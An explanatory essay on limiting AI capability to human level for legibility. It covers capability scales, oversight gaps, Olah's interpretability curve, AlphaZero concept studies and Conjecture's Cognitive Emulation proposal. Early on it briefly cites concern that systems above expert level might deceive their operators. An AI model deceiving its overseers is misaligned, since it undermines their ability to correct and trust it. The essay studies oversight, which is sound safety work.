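# How capable should an AI system be relative to people? Human-level legibility against maximal performance

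## What it means to set an AI system's capability relative to people

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can build the strongest system that their methods and money allow, or they can keep a system's ability close enough to that of people for people to follow its work. A stronger system proves harder theorems, writes longer programs and makes fewer simple mistakes. Limiting the system's ability keeps its work understandable to an overseer, meaning the person or weaker AI system that judges, corrects or approves that work. As a system gets stronger, it gives more answers that its overseer could not have produced, and the overseer often cannot tell a good answer of this kind from a plausible bad one.

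In a framework from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, greater capability reduces errors but makes the remaining failures harder to find. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, expect general systems at the level of human experts to make fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks than weaker ones. They associate many of the gravest concerns with systems above that level, which might deceive their operators while outperforming them on a broad range of tasks.

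How much harder a system's work becomes to check as its capability rises depends on the task. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together to verify the answer. If all work were this easy to check, there would be little reason to limit capability. But the blogger thezvi argues in *New Math from OpenAI* that checking is not always easier than producing, and an essay or a business plan has no comparable test. Legibility is the extent to which an overseer can follow a system's output or reasoning well enough to spot errors in it. Developers sometimes give up performance to gain legibility, and this loss is known as the legibility tax.

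### A task, a comparison group and a budget

"Human level" means little until someone names the task and the people. In 2021 OpenAI gave the same simple mathematics problems to a language model and to children aged nine to 12. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, according to Mint, in *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. The model was close to human level compared with those children. But OpenAI's researchers thought a bright middle-school pupil should solve every problem, and the model fell well short of that standard.

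A system's capability level is its performance on a stated task compared with a stated group of people. Morris and colleagues use this comparison to build a scale for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scale has five levels above software with no AI.

| Level | Threshold on a task | Narrow systems that Morris and colleagues place there |
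|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (Go) |
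| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structure) and Stockfish (chess) |

From the second level up, the comparison group is adults who have the skill in question. A system's English prose competes only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. For a task T, a group G and a budget B of time, money and tools, the idea comes to a fraction:

level = (people in G whom the system matches or beats on T within B) ÷ (all people in G)

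That fraction depends heavily on the choice of G. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a "well-educated adult", who could not follow most research mathematics, so a model could outperform that adult and still do worse than every specialist. Comparing systems with skilled adults is stricter, but it leaves open how skilled a person must be to count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

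Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A chess program slightly better than the world champion and one that the champion could never beat are both at Level 5, although an overseer would notice the difference. The capability gap, which is the difference in ability between a system and whoever oversees it, is a more useful measure for oversight. A program as good as the median tax lawyer is only at Level 2, but the gap is wide if a shopkeeper has to approve its advice, while there may be no gap if a senior tax lawyer does.

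The resources allowed to each side matter because people and machines use different ones. FrontierMath is a collection of research-grade mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, while a model gets at most 1,000,000 tokens (fragments of words, counting both what it reads and what it writes) and may run Python code. The comparison also depends on people's tools, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether those should include AI. They point out that a self-driving car should probably be compared with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the driver it would replace.

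### Speed and copies

A percentile describes the quality of one piece of work. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of a system that programs as well as the median programmer and ten times as fast. No single program is better than the median programmer's, but the copies produce as much per hour as 10,000 such programmers, and they can also run overnight.

Repeated attempts can also produce answers that one person would rarely reach. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.1, twenty attempts give about an 88% chance of at least one success. This helps only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt among the failures, so checking is again the bottleneck.

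*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this prospect for AI research. Automated researchers could run in parallel around the clock while computing power was available, producing more experiments, code and decisions for people to review. If reviewing a program takes a tenth of the time a person needs to write one, the firm with 1,000 copies needs 1,000 full-time reviewers. Holding the quality of each answer at human level is therefore not enough to let people review all the output. The developer also has to limit the volume or accept that people will see only a sample.

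OpenAI's release of mathematics in October 2026 gives an idea of how much work an AI system can produce, although its results were well above ordinary human quality. The company ran an unreleased model on roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, as ETV Bharat reported in *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Each result took about three hours of computing on average. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton called the release the start of a process, because people still needed time to understand the work.

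### One model, many levels

An AI system's capability profile consists of its level on each task. The profile of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is very uneven.

Astra is strongest in mathematics. It scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier, against 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported these figures, which come from OpenAI itself. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and 40 correct answers on the other 41 would give 97.6%. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason for some caution. Still, a week later the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

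ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they are scored on both finishing and using few actions. Members of the public can solve every game. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% when run in its Standard harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. So a model that had solved nearly all of a set of problems meant for research mathematicians fell well short on these games.

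That comparison depends heavily on how much the model reasons. Changing only this setting in the same harness moved its score between 17.5% and 62.7%. In a second harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra reached 99.9%, and at its maximum reasoning setting it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because the median excludes players who never finished, it is a somewhat tougher standard than the median person.

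The two harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one step to the next. In the Standard harness, it relies on notes that ARC Prize can read. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning, in a form hidden from ARC Prize, and condenses long conversations. The model scored 37 points higher with the Provider Adapter, but outsiders could inspect less of what it carried forward. The condensing may account for part of the gain, so the 37 points don't measure how much the model loses by relying on readable notes alone.

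Later tests show other weaknesses. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a set of 206 long professional tasks in 11 fields. The best model completed 12% of them (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Astra completed 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Some of the shortfall came from safety filters that blocked work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. These scores are shares of tasks completed and do not compare the models with people. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uneven. By late November it led the same test but was bad at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

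Morris and colleagues allow for such profiles. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far higher on some. They want developers to publish this mix of levels, and they warn that the order in which a system acquires skills can matter for safety, because strong chemical engineering skills could be dangerous in a system that doesn't yet have strong ethical reasoning. A model that matches the median person on average can be superhuman at the task where its overseer most needs to follow it, so anyone who wants to hold a system near human level has to specify which tasks the limit covers.

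### Weak, human-like and checkable

People who favour human-level systems tend to want them to be weak, human-like and checkable, but these properties do not necessarily come together. A weak system performs poorly on a task. A human-like system makes the decisions people would make, or reaches its decisions the way people do. Checkability, the part of legibility that researchers can measure, means that a verifier can accept a system's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones, including any made to mislead.

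Being less capable does not make an AI system more humanlike. According to Mint, AI tools were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry" around the time that OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Few people who could earn that score would make that mistake. An overseer who expects a weak system to fail where a weak student fails will look for errors in the wrong places.

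A system can also be human-like without being checkable. Suppose a program is trained to reproduce a veteran radiologist's verdicts from the scans alone. Its verdicts could match hers for nearly every patient, and a trainee would still find them at least as hard to check as hers.

A system's output can also be checkable even if the system is neither weak nor human-like. Many of the proofs in OpenAI's October release went through Lean, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows. The result does not depend on how strong the prover was or whether it worked as a mathematician would. By the end of October the authors had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. Readers may still find a proof that passes hard to understand, so an output can be checkable without being fully legible.

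Morris and colleagues deliberately define the percentile levels by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, so two systems at Level 2 may differ completely in how human-like or checkable they are.

### What oversight asks of the overseer

Chan and colleagues define oversight in AI research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the outputs one wants. Reviewing a system's code for errors is an example. The definition also applies to other work. Under it, an overseer needs enough expertise to recognise a mistake, enough time and good enough tools to look for one, and the power to act on it. A reviewer who signs off work she does not understand is therefore not overseeing it, even though she has control, and neither is a knowledgeable bystander who has no power to change it.

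An organisation with the capacity for oversight may still skip review to save money or out of negligence. Chan and colleagues therefore track the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The oversight gap differs from the capability gap. A mathematician of modest ability who has a reliable proof checker can oversee a prover far more capable than she is. An excellent engineer who has to approve ten thousand files by Friday cannot oversee even programs she could have written herself.

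Automation could widen or narrow the oversight gap. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and they can take over routine tasks, which gives researchers more time to review. But researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice faults. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effect will be larger. They propose that companies measure this, for instance by recording how researchers spend their time and by rechecking past work for errors that reviewers missed.

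### Ways to set a level

A developer or a government that wants to limit capability relative to people has several means to hand.

- Attenuation lowers a strong system's performance by simple means such as less search or less training, as chess programs do for weaker opponents.
- Imitation trains a system to do what people of a given skill would do, so that their ability becomes its target.
- Composition builds a system out of parts that engineers already understand, and adds ability only as fast as they can explain it.
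- Restricted access leaves the system as strong as it was and limits who may use it, as Google did when it opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model only to selected cybersecurity teams, according to Tamindir.
- Legal limits forbid developers to build or release systems above a stated threshold, or require a licence for it.

Developers can also leave a system's capability unchanged and limit how much it does unattended. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on its own scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone, and they stress that nobody has to give a system all the autonomy its abilities would support. For example, they say a driving school will still want cars that cannot drive themselves, even when other cars can do so everywhere.

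## The claim that models are easiest to understand near human level

One argument for aiming near human level is that models may be easiest to understand there. Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, suspected that people find a model's internal concepts clearest when the model is about as good as they are. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described a curve Olah liked to draw, in which models become harder to understand as they get stronger, then easier, and then harder again.

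### Olah's curve

Very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area, age and a few other facts by fixed numbers and adding the results, and anyone can read those numbers. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts their task requires, so they rely on confused approximations. An image classifier too small to represent the full concept of a dog might instead detect a mixture of fur, grass and collars.

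Larger models have room for the proper concepts, which makes them easier to understand. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, more interpretable than AlexNet, an older, less accurate one. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human performance. Beyond that point, he thought, their concepts would stay crisp but increasingly be ones that people don't have. In a comment under the post, he said he expected these alien concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but to take more and more effort to understand.

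Hubinger warns that *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is his own interpretation of what Olah believes, though Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. The curve is still a hypothesis, and the post's only evidence for the middle of it is the comparison between InceptionV1 and AlexNet.

### What the curve implies for choosing a level

If Olah is right, a developer who wants to understand a model's internals should avoid making it too weak as well as too strong. Attenuating a model by training it less might then make it harder to understand, because its concepts could be confused. Reducing a chess program's search would not confuse its concepts, since the network that evaluates positions stays the same, but it would not make alien concepts more familiar.

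A model with uneven capabilities could also be at several points on the curve at once. Its concepts might already be alien in mathematics but still confused in unfamiliar games. The curve covers only a model's internal concepts, but a person can check a proof with Lean, or read a model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer), without understanding the network that produced it.

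For proposals such as Cognitive Emulation, which would limit systems to human ability, the most important part of the claim is that models become harder to understand beyond human level. Hubinger doubts that this decline is unavoidable. He thinks it occurs only because the overseer is an unaided person, and that an overseer with enough help from AI might find stronger models just as easy to interpret, or even easier.

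Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, was sceptical about the improvement before that point. He argued that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People understand one another's concepts well enough, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring. He also doubted that researchers knew what the seemingly human concepts in image classifiers were, because the artificial images that most strongly excite a network's units can be unrecognisable.

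### Evidence that concepts get clearer

The most direct test of the improvement came from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine image networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They picked units at random from each network, where a unit is one channel that responds more strongly to some images than to others.

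Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least. They then had to say which of two new images would excite it more, so guessing would score 50%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those passed the quality checks.

With natural photographs as a guide, people scored about 80%, and their scores varied little between networks. The nine networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which Olah had contrasted with AlexNet. AlexNet was not among the nine, so the study doesn't contradict his example, but the further improvement he expected after InceptionV1 did not appear.

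This might be because the researchers tested single units. If a network spreads each concept over many units, such a test could miss concepts that are perfectly clear, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. But the 80% probably overstates how well people understood any of the networks, because it came from images at the extremes of each unit's response. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, scores dropped sharply, which suggests that people had only a limited grasp of what a unit does in general.

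Evidence from chess supports the idea better. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* explains that this makes it a demanding test because the networks in which researchers had previously found human concepts were trained on human-made data and did not exceed human performance.

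In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for chess concepts at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to more complex ones, such as how freely the pieces can move. For each concept, they used up to 100,000 positions from human games to fit a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts the concept from the network's internal activity. They then tested the probe on positions that were not used to fit it.

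For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps out of a million, and then improved rapidly. After 128,000 steps, the relative values AlphaZero implicitly gave the pieces were close to those chess players commonly accept. So a system can acquire human concepts as it gets stronger, even without human examples.

This result fits the improvement Olah described but doesn't confirm his explanation. AlphaZero's network stayed the same size throughout, so the researchers varied training rather than capacity. A low probe score early in training could mean either that a concept is confused or that it is absent. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network but doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose moves.

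### Evidence that concepts become alien

Image classifiers are the clearest case of a rise followed by a fall, though in how closely they resemble people rather than in how easy they are to understand. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their main source of human data was ClickMe, a game in which players marked the parts of a picture that they thought identified the object. The researchers measured how well the pixels that most affected each network's answer matched the parts players had marked. A score of 100% meant that a network matched people as closely as two groups of people matched each other.

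The best match, from DenseNet121, was only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match tended to get worse. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, with 85.8% of its answers correct, but its match with people was 22%, no better than that of BagNet33, which got 63% of its answers right. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat a crude control that used the same map, centred on the middle of the picture, for every image.

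The researchers found a similar trade-off in a smaller set of 200 images and in an experiment on how people use what they see. In that experiment, 199 participants had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. BagNet33 matched their pattern of decisions most closely, so by this measure the peak was at a much lower accuracy than DenseNet121's. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the trade-off from the same three datasets, so it is not an independent check.

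The cause of the decline is unclear. The best networks may now be better than people at the task, perhaps partly because they use alien concepts. But Fel and colleagues think it equally likely that the networks exploit shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with a certain object. ImageNet's labels also contain errors, so a higher score doesn't prove better vision. If shortcuts are the cause, the concepts of the most accurate networks are closer to Olah's confused ones than to his alien ones.

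Fel and colleagues also found a way to reduce the conflict. Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to the usual objective. In simplified form:

training loss = classification error + λ × mismatch between the network's map and people's map

The maps show which parts of the image matter, and λ sets how heavily a mismatch counts. Harmonizing a vision transformer, a common type of image network, raised its match with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its classification performance by 4%. Its decisions in the animal experiment also became more human-like, though the penalty did not target them. The loss of human-likeness therefore came at least partly from how developers had trained these networks and was not an unavoidable result of greater accuracy.

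Being human-like in this sense may not make a network easier to oversee. Zimmermann and colleagues found that networks whose decisions were closer to people's did not have units that were easier to understand. Neither study tested whether people could catch a harmonized network's mistakes more easily.

There are also signs that AlphaZero's internal activity became harder to understand as it got stronger. During training, that activity came to match the threat score computed by Stockfish 8, an older chess program, more closely, then less closely as AlphaZero improved further. When McGrath and colleagues automatically broke down the later layers' activity into components, they could not explain most of them. But Stockfish's formula is only a stand-in for how people think about threats, and AlphaZero may have refined the human idea instead of abandoning it. The researchers also studied the network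 without the search that brings AlphaZero to superhuman strength, so the network alone may not have been as far beyond people as AlphaZero's results suggest.

All of these experiments used image networks or a chess program, so applying the curve to language models is an extrapolation. McGrath and colleagues mention earlier research that found the grammatical structure of sentences inside language models, but that doesn't show how concepts change with capability. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which could keep their concepts human for longer than AlphaZero's. Training them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers is more like self-play and could have the opposite effect, though both ideas are conjectures.

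### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If people can learn alien concepts, we lose less understanding by going beyond human level than the curve suggests. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then to teach them to four grandmasters.

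They first checked whether such concepts were likely to exist. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and as many from human games, and counted the independent directions in which its internal activity varied. In one late layer, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, about 5% fewer. The count is a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but the difference suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't.

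To find individual concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a vector v, a direction in the network's activity, on which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected one at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the chosen and rejected lines. If AlphaZero plans to avoid something, the inequality reverses. Many vectors could satisfy this condition, so the method favours one with few non-zero entries.

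The researchers then kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which didn't know the concept, could learn it from examples, and only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games captured it better than those in human games. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates, and filtering for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest, which left fewer than 2%. The grandmasters therefore studied a small, carefully chosen selection. This doesn't mean that people could never learn the discarded concepts, since some of them were familiar ideas or applied to a single position.

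Each of the four grandmasters first tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles (13 of 52) before studying the lines and 47% (24 of 51) afterwards. All four improved; the largest gain was from none of 12 to five of 12, and the smallest was from six of 16 to seven of 15. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

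One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, then brought it back to that square. The extra step weakened the opponent's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but giving up the queen for a long-term advantage breaks a basic principle of chess. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four to solving two of four.

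Other lessons failed. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes a concept that involves playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster had rejected the move because the opponent could keep the extra material.

These results are promising but weak. There were only four pupils, and the puzzles before and after the lesson may have differed in difficulty. All four received the lesson, so the study can't show whether they learned the concepts or learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level already look for such moves routinely.

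It is also uncertain how much of AlphaZero's strangeness comes from its strength. Schut and colleagues suggest in the preprint that some of the strangeness comes from the program's goals. People often simplify a winning position to finish the game safely, while AlphaZero had no incentive in training to win quickly and sometimes chooses a slow plan. A weaker program with the same incentives might seem just as odd. Versions of AlphaZero trained for the same length of time can also favor different moves. McGrath and colleagues found that in one common opening, one version gave a particular reply a probability of 92.8% and another gave it 5.5%, although many players consider that reply and the main alternative equally good.

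A more serious limitation for oversight is that the grandmasters scored points for finding AlphaZero's move, whereas an overseer has to notice when a system's move is wrong. A grandmaster who had learned to copy AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored just as well. The researchers also found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, so a grandmaster who had learned one might struggle to explain it to a colleague. The grandmasters were also in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, so the capability gap was about as small as it could be for a human overseer of AlphaZero.

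## Cognitive Emulation, a proposal to build systems bounded to human ability

Olah suspected that models are clearest near human level, but a developer would still need a way to keep them there. Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in London by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, proposed one in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It wanted to build systems from parts that engineers understand, so that they could predict what a system would be able to do and keep it within the range of human ability.

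Conjecture wanted to build systems with predictable limits, which it considered a far simpler goal than building a system that people could safely leave alone to pursue humanity's interests. People could then use these limited systems to speed up research on the harder problem of making much stronger AI safe.

### Human reasoning without a human brain

In computing, an emulator makes one machine behave like another without copying its circuits, as when a laptop runs games written for an old console. Conjecture used the word in the same sense, because it wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought without copying the neurons. Its slogan was that a system should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

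Engineers could implement each step with ordinary code or a neural network, as long as the step did what a person's reasoning would do there and had no hidden side effects, which Conjecture calls leaks.

Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. Most modern machine learning is Magic, and so is much human intuition. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and to record where they used it and why. It took the idea from Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers who need to bypass the protection mark that code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

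If engineers know where each ability comes from, they have a better chance of predicting the limits of the whole system. Developers of large language models lack this knowledge. They can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall with more training, but not which abilities will appear. Conjecture points out that users discovered many abilities of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, long after its release. A developer who keeps enlarging such a model might therefore make it dangerous without noticing.

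But understanding a system today may not tell us what it will be able to do later. If neuroscientists fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what she can do now but perhaps not what she will be able to do at 30. A limit on an emulation's abilities would have to cover whatever it could learn after its release.

The proposal also differs from brain uploading, which would scan a person's brain and simulate it on a computer. Supporters of uploading trust the copying process, because a faithful copy of a decent person should behave as that person would, but the simulation would still be a black box. Conjecture wanted a system that people could trust because they could inspect it, however it was built.

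### Why institutions presuppose human-level actors

Many rules work partly because the people they govern can do a limited amount of work. A small court can handle its caseload because few people have time to prepare thousands of claims. An auditor can check just a sample of invoices because a dishonest clerk can forge a limited number each day.

Conjecture argues that ordinary laws will not work for AGI because they assume everyone has roughly human abilities, which nobody can guarantee of a general AI system. If developers could keep a system within human limits, existing laws and management practices could apply to it much as they do to people.

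This argument relies on our familiarity with people. Conjecture claims that we know from long experience where people behave acceptably, or at least where the damage they do stays within acceptable limits. It does not claim that people are inherently safe, or that they would stay safe under extreme conditions.

The proposal's test of success is that developers can replace the people in any scheme with emulations without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves. Suppose a junior lawyer reviews contracts and takes difficult questions to a partner, who also rechecks one review in ten. If an emulation replaces the junior, the partner's checks should catch about as many errors as before, and difficult questions should still reach her. If the emulation reviews 500 contracts a day, she can no longer recheck one in ten, so the replacement has changed the scheme even if each review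 is only as good as the junior's.

Conjecture calls this a good way to distinguish an emulation from a slightly fancier unaligned AGI, but the test only measures behaviour. A neural network trained end to end on thousands of junior lawyers' reviews might pass it for months, although nobody would understand how it reached its conclusions. A system could also pass in ordinary conditions and still fail in a rare situation that the trial didn't include.

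Institutions also rely on people's motives. Conjecture notes that law assumes that people are constrained by emotion, culture and self-preservation as well as by limited ability. People obey the law partly because they fear prison or disgrace. Yet the proposal expects engineers to be able to leave out most human emotions, values and desires, so that users can direct a system to many different tasks. Such a system might have human abilities but no fear of prison, so the threat of punishment would not deter it.

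The best reply is that the law can still deter the people who build and use the system if investigators can trace a harmful decision to someone. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) gives an example. If a Facebook programmer wrote a line of code that made an ethnic minority's posts less popular, a court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers responsible. If a neural network learned to do the same thing, there would be no such line, and the company could blame the algorithm.

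Traceability would not prevent deliberate harm. Conjecture says plainly that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster with an emulation.

### A contract reviewed in two ways

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published five months after the proposal, describes more concretely how such a system might look. Engineers would break human reasoning into explicit steps and build a specific module for each, using language models sparingly. They would collect these modules, which Conjecture calls macros, in libraries, and users could read and edit the steps.

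Suppose a company wants to know whether it can leave a 40-page supply contract on 60 days' notice or less. An end-to-end model takes in the contract and the question, and outputs a report that the notice terms are acceptable. The report may include a convincing explanation, but the same network generates it, and it need not match the computation behind the verdict. Everything between the contract and the report is Magic, so a lawyer has to read the contract herself to check the report properly.

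A chain of smaller steps might look like this:

| Step | Who or what does it | What a reviewer can inspect | Magic that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the contract into clauses | Ordinary code | The code and the list of clauses | None |
| Label each clause by subject | Language model | The label beside each clause | How the model chose the label |
| Extract the notice period, with a quotation | Language model, with code to confirm that the quotation is in the contract | The number of days and the quotation | How the model read the sentence |
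| Compare the period with the 60-day limit | Ordinary code | The rule and the result | None |
| List other clauses that change the answer | Language model | The list | How the model judged each clause, including those it left out |
| Decide whether to sign | Lawyer | Her written reasons | Her intuition |

Suppose clause 18 allows 30 days' notice, but clause 31 prevents any notice from taking effect in the first three years. The end-to-end model misses clause 31 and approves the contract. The chain could make the same mistake, but its record would show that it had relied on clause 18 and found no other relevant clause. A lawyer who knows that supply contracts often have a minimum term would see which step to doubt. An engineer could then add a rule that sends every clause about the contract's length to a person.

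The chain makes the mistake easier to find, but a reader could still miss it because an empty list is easy to overlook. Three of the six steps still depend on a language model, including most of the difficult reading, but the chain limits the Magic to small questions with visible answers.

A program can be easy to read and still leave nearly all of its work to Magic. Leahy and Alfour show a complete one-line program for their software platform that prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer. It is clear what the line does and where it calls the model, but nobody can see why the model returns one animal rather than another.

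### Could anyone build it, and would it compete?

Some early readers complained that the proposal described a goal, a system that reasons like a person and hides nothing, without a method for building one. Conjecture withheld most technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general systems they could. The concern is reasonable, since a method for understanding where abilities come from might also help a rival add more of them. But without the details, outsiders could not test the central claim. The later documents describe some of the engineering, but Leahy and Alfour still left the questions of what human cognition is and how to reproduce it for "another day".

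Critics also expected the approach to lose to end-to-end training. For decades, researchers tried to build AI from reasoning steps they designed themselves, and large neural networks then overtook most of that work. Conjecture admits that its path to AGI is slower, and compares its approach to Deep Blue, a chess program that required a lot of specialised human work, and end-to-end training to AlphaZero, which is in some sense simpler and far stronger. Unlike the older researchers, Conjecture's engineers could use language models as components, so their systems could keep some of what end-to-end training had achieved.

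Splitting up a task can still cost accuracy, because errors accumulate. Suppose each of the three language-model steps in the contract review is right 97% of the time, the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. The chain is then right about 91% of the time:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91

An end-to-end model that is right 95% of the time would do better. If reviewers catch none of that model's errors, they have to catch about 43% of the chain's errors for the two to be equally accurate. The argument for the chain therefore depends on how many more errors people find when they can see the steps. Conjecture's proposal, introduction and roadmap contain no measurement of this.

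In its introduction, Conjecture says that its systems will deliberately be less powerful than superintelligence, because it sees no safe way to scale autonomous black boxes that far. Leahy and Alfour assume that society will decide not to go straight for superintelligence, and they leave the details to a separate policy plan. Without such a decision, less careful rivals could still build something stronger, even if a careful developer built exactly what Conjecture proposed. Even so, Leahy and Alfour expect systems that people can audit to be extremely valuable, since the economy already runs on human reasoning.

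### How far human-likeness helps

A system can be human-like without being transparent, as with the program that copied a radiologist's verdicts. A strong chess player often can't say why she considered only three of the 30 moves available. A program that was good at chess for the same reasons would need something like her intuition, and much of it would be Magic by Conjecture's definition.

Imitating people and minimising Magic can conflict, so Conjecture accepts Magic where a useful function requires it. But the more a job depends on intuition, the less an emulation of it would differ from the black boxes it is meant to replace. Contract review suits the approach well because lawyers already write down many of their rules and reasons.

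People aren't reliably safe, either. Human-run companies have sold dangerous products, and Conjecture's own worries began with a race between human-run AI companies. A supporter can reply that engineers could take precautions with an emulation that employers could never take with staff, such as pausing it, restoring it to an earlier state and running it through the same situation thousands of times. Institutions also learn. Food and medicine, though far from perfect, are safer than they were in Victorian times. But that progress was slow, and it may not be a good guide to how quickly institutions could adapt to a new kind of worker.

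The comparison with people is even weaker when the system runs fast or in many copies, as with the firm that needed 1,000 reviewers for its 1,000 copies. At 100 times human speed, an emulation would do a 40-year career's worth of work in less than five months.

Conjecture rules out autonomous agents and swarms, and wants a person to stay involved while the system builds modules for new tasks. This addresses the danger well but makes the benefits harder to obtain. A single emulation working at human speed does little that a new employee couldn't. Conjecture also hoped that emulations would vastly accelerate research on AI safety, but if people have to review each important step, the research can go only as fast as they do.

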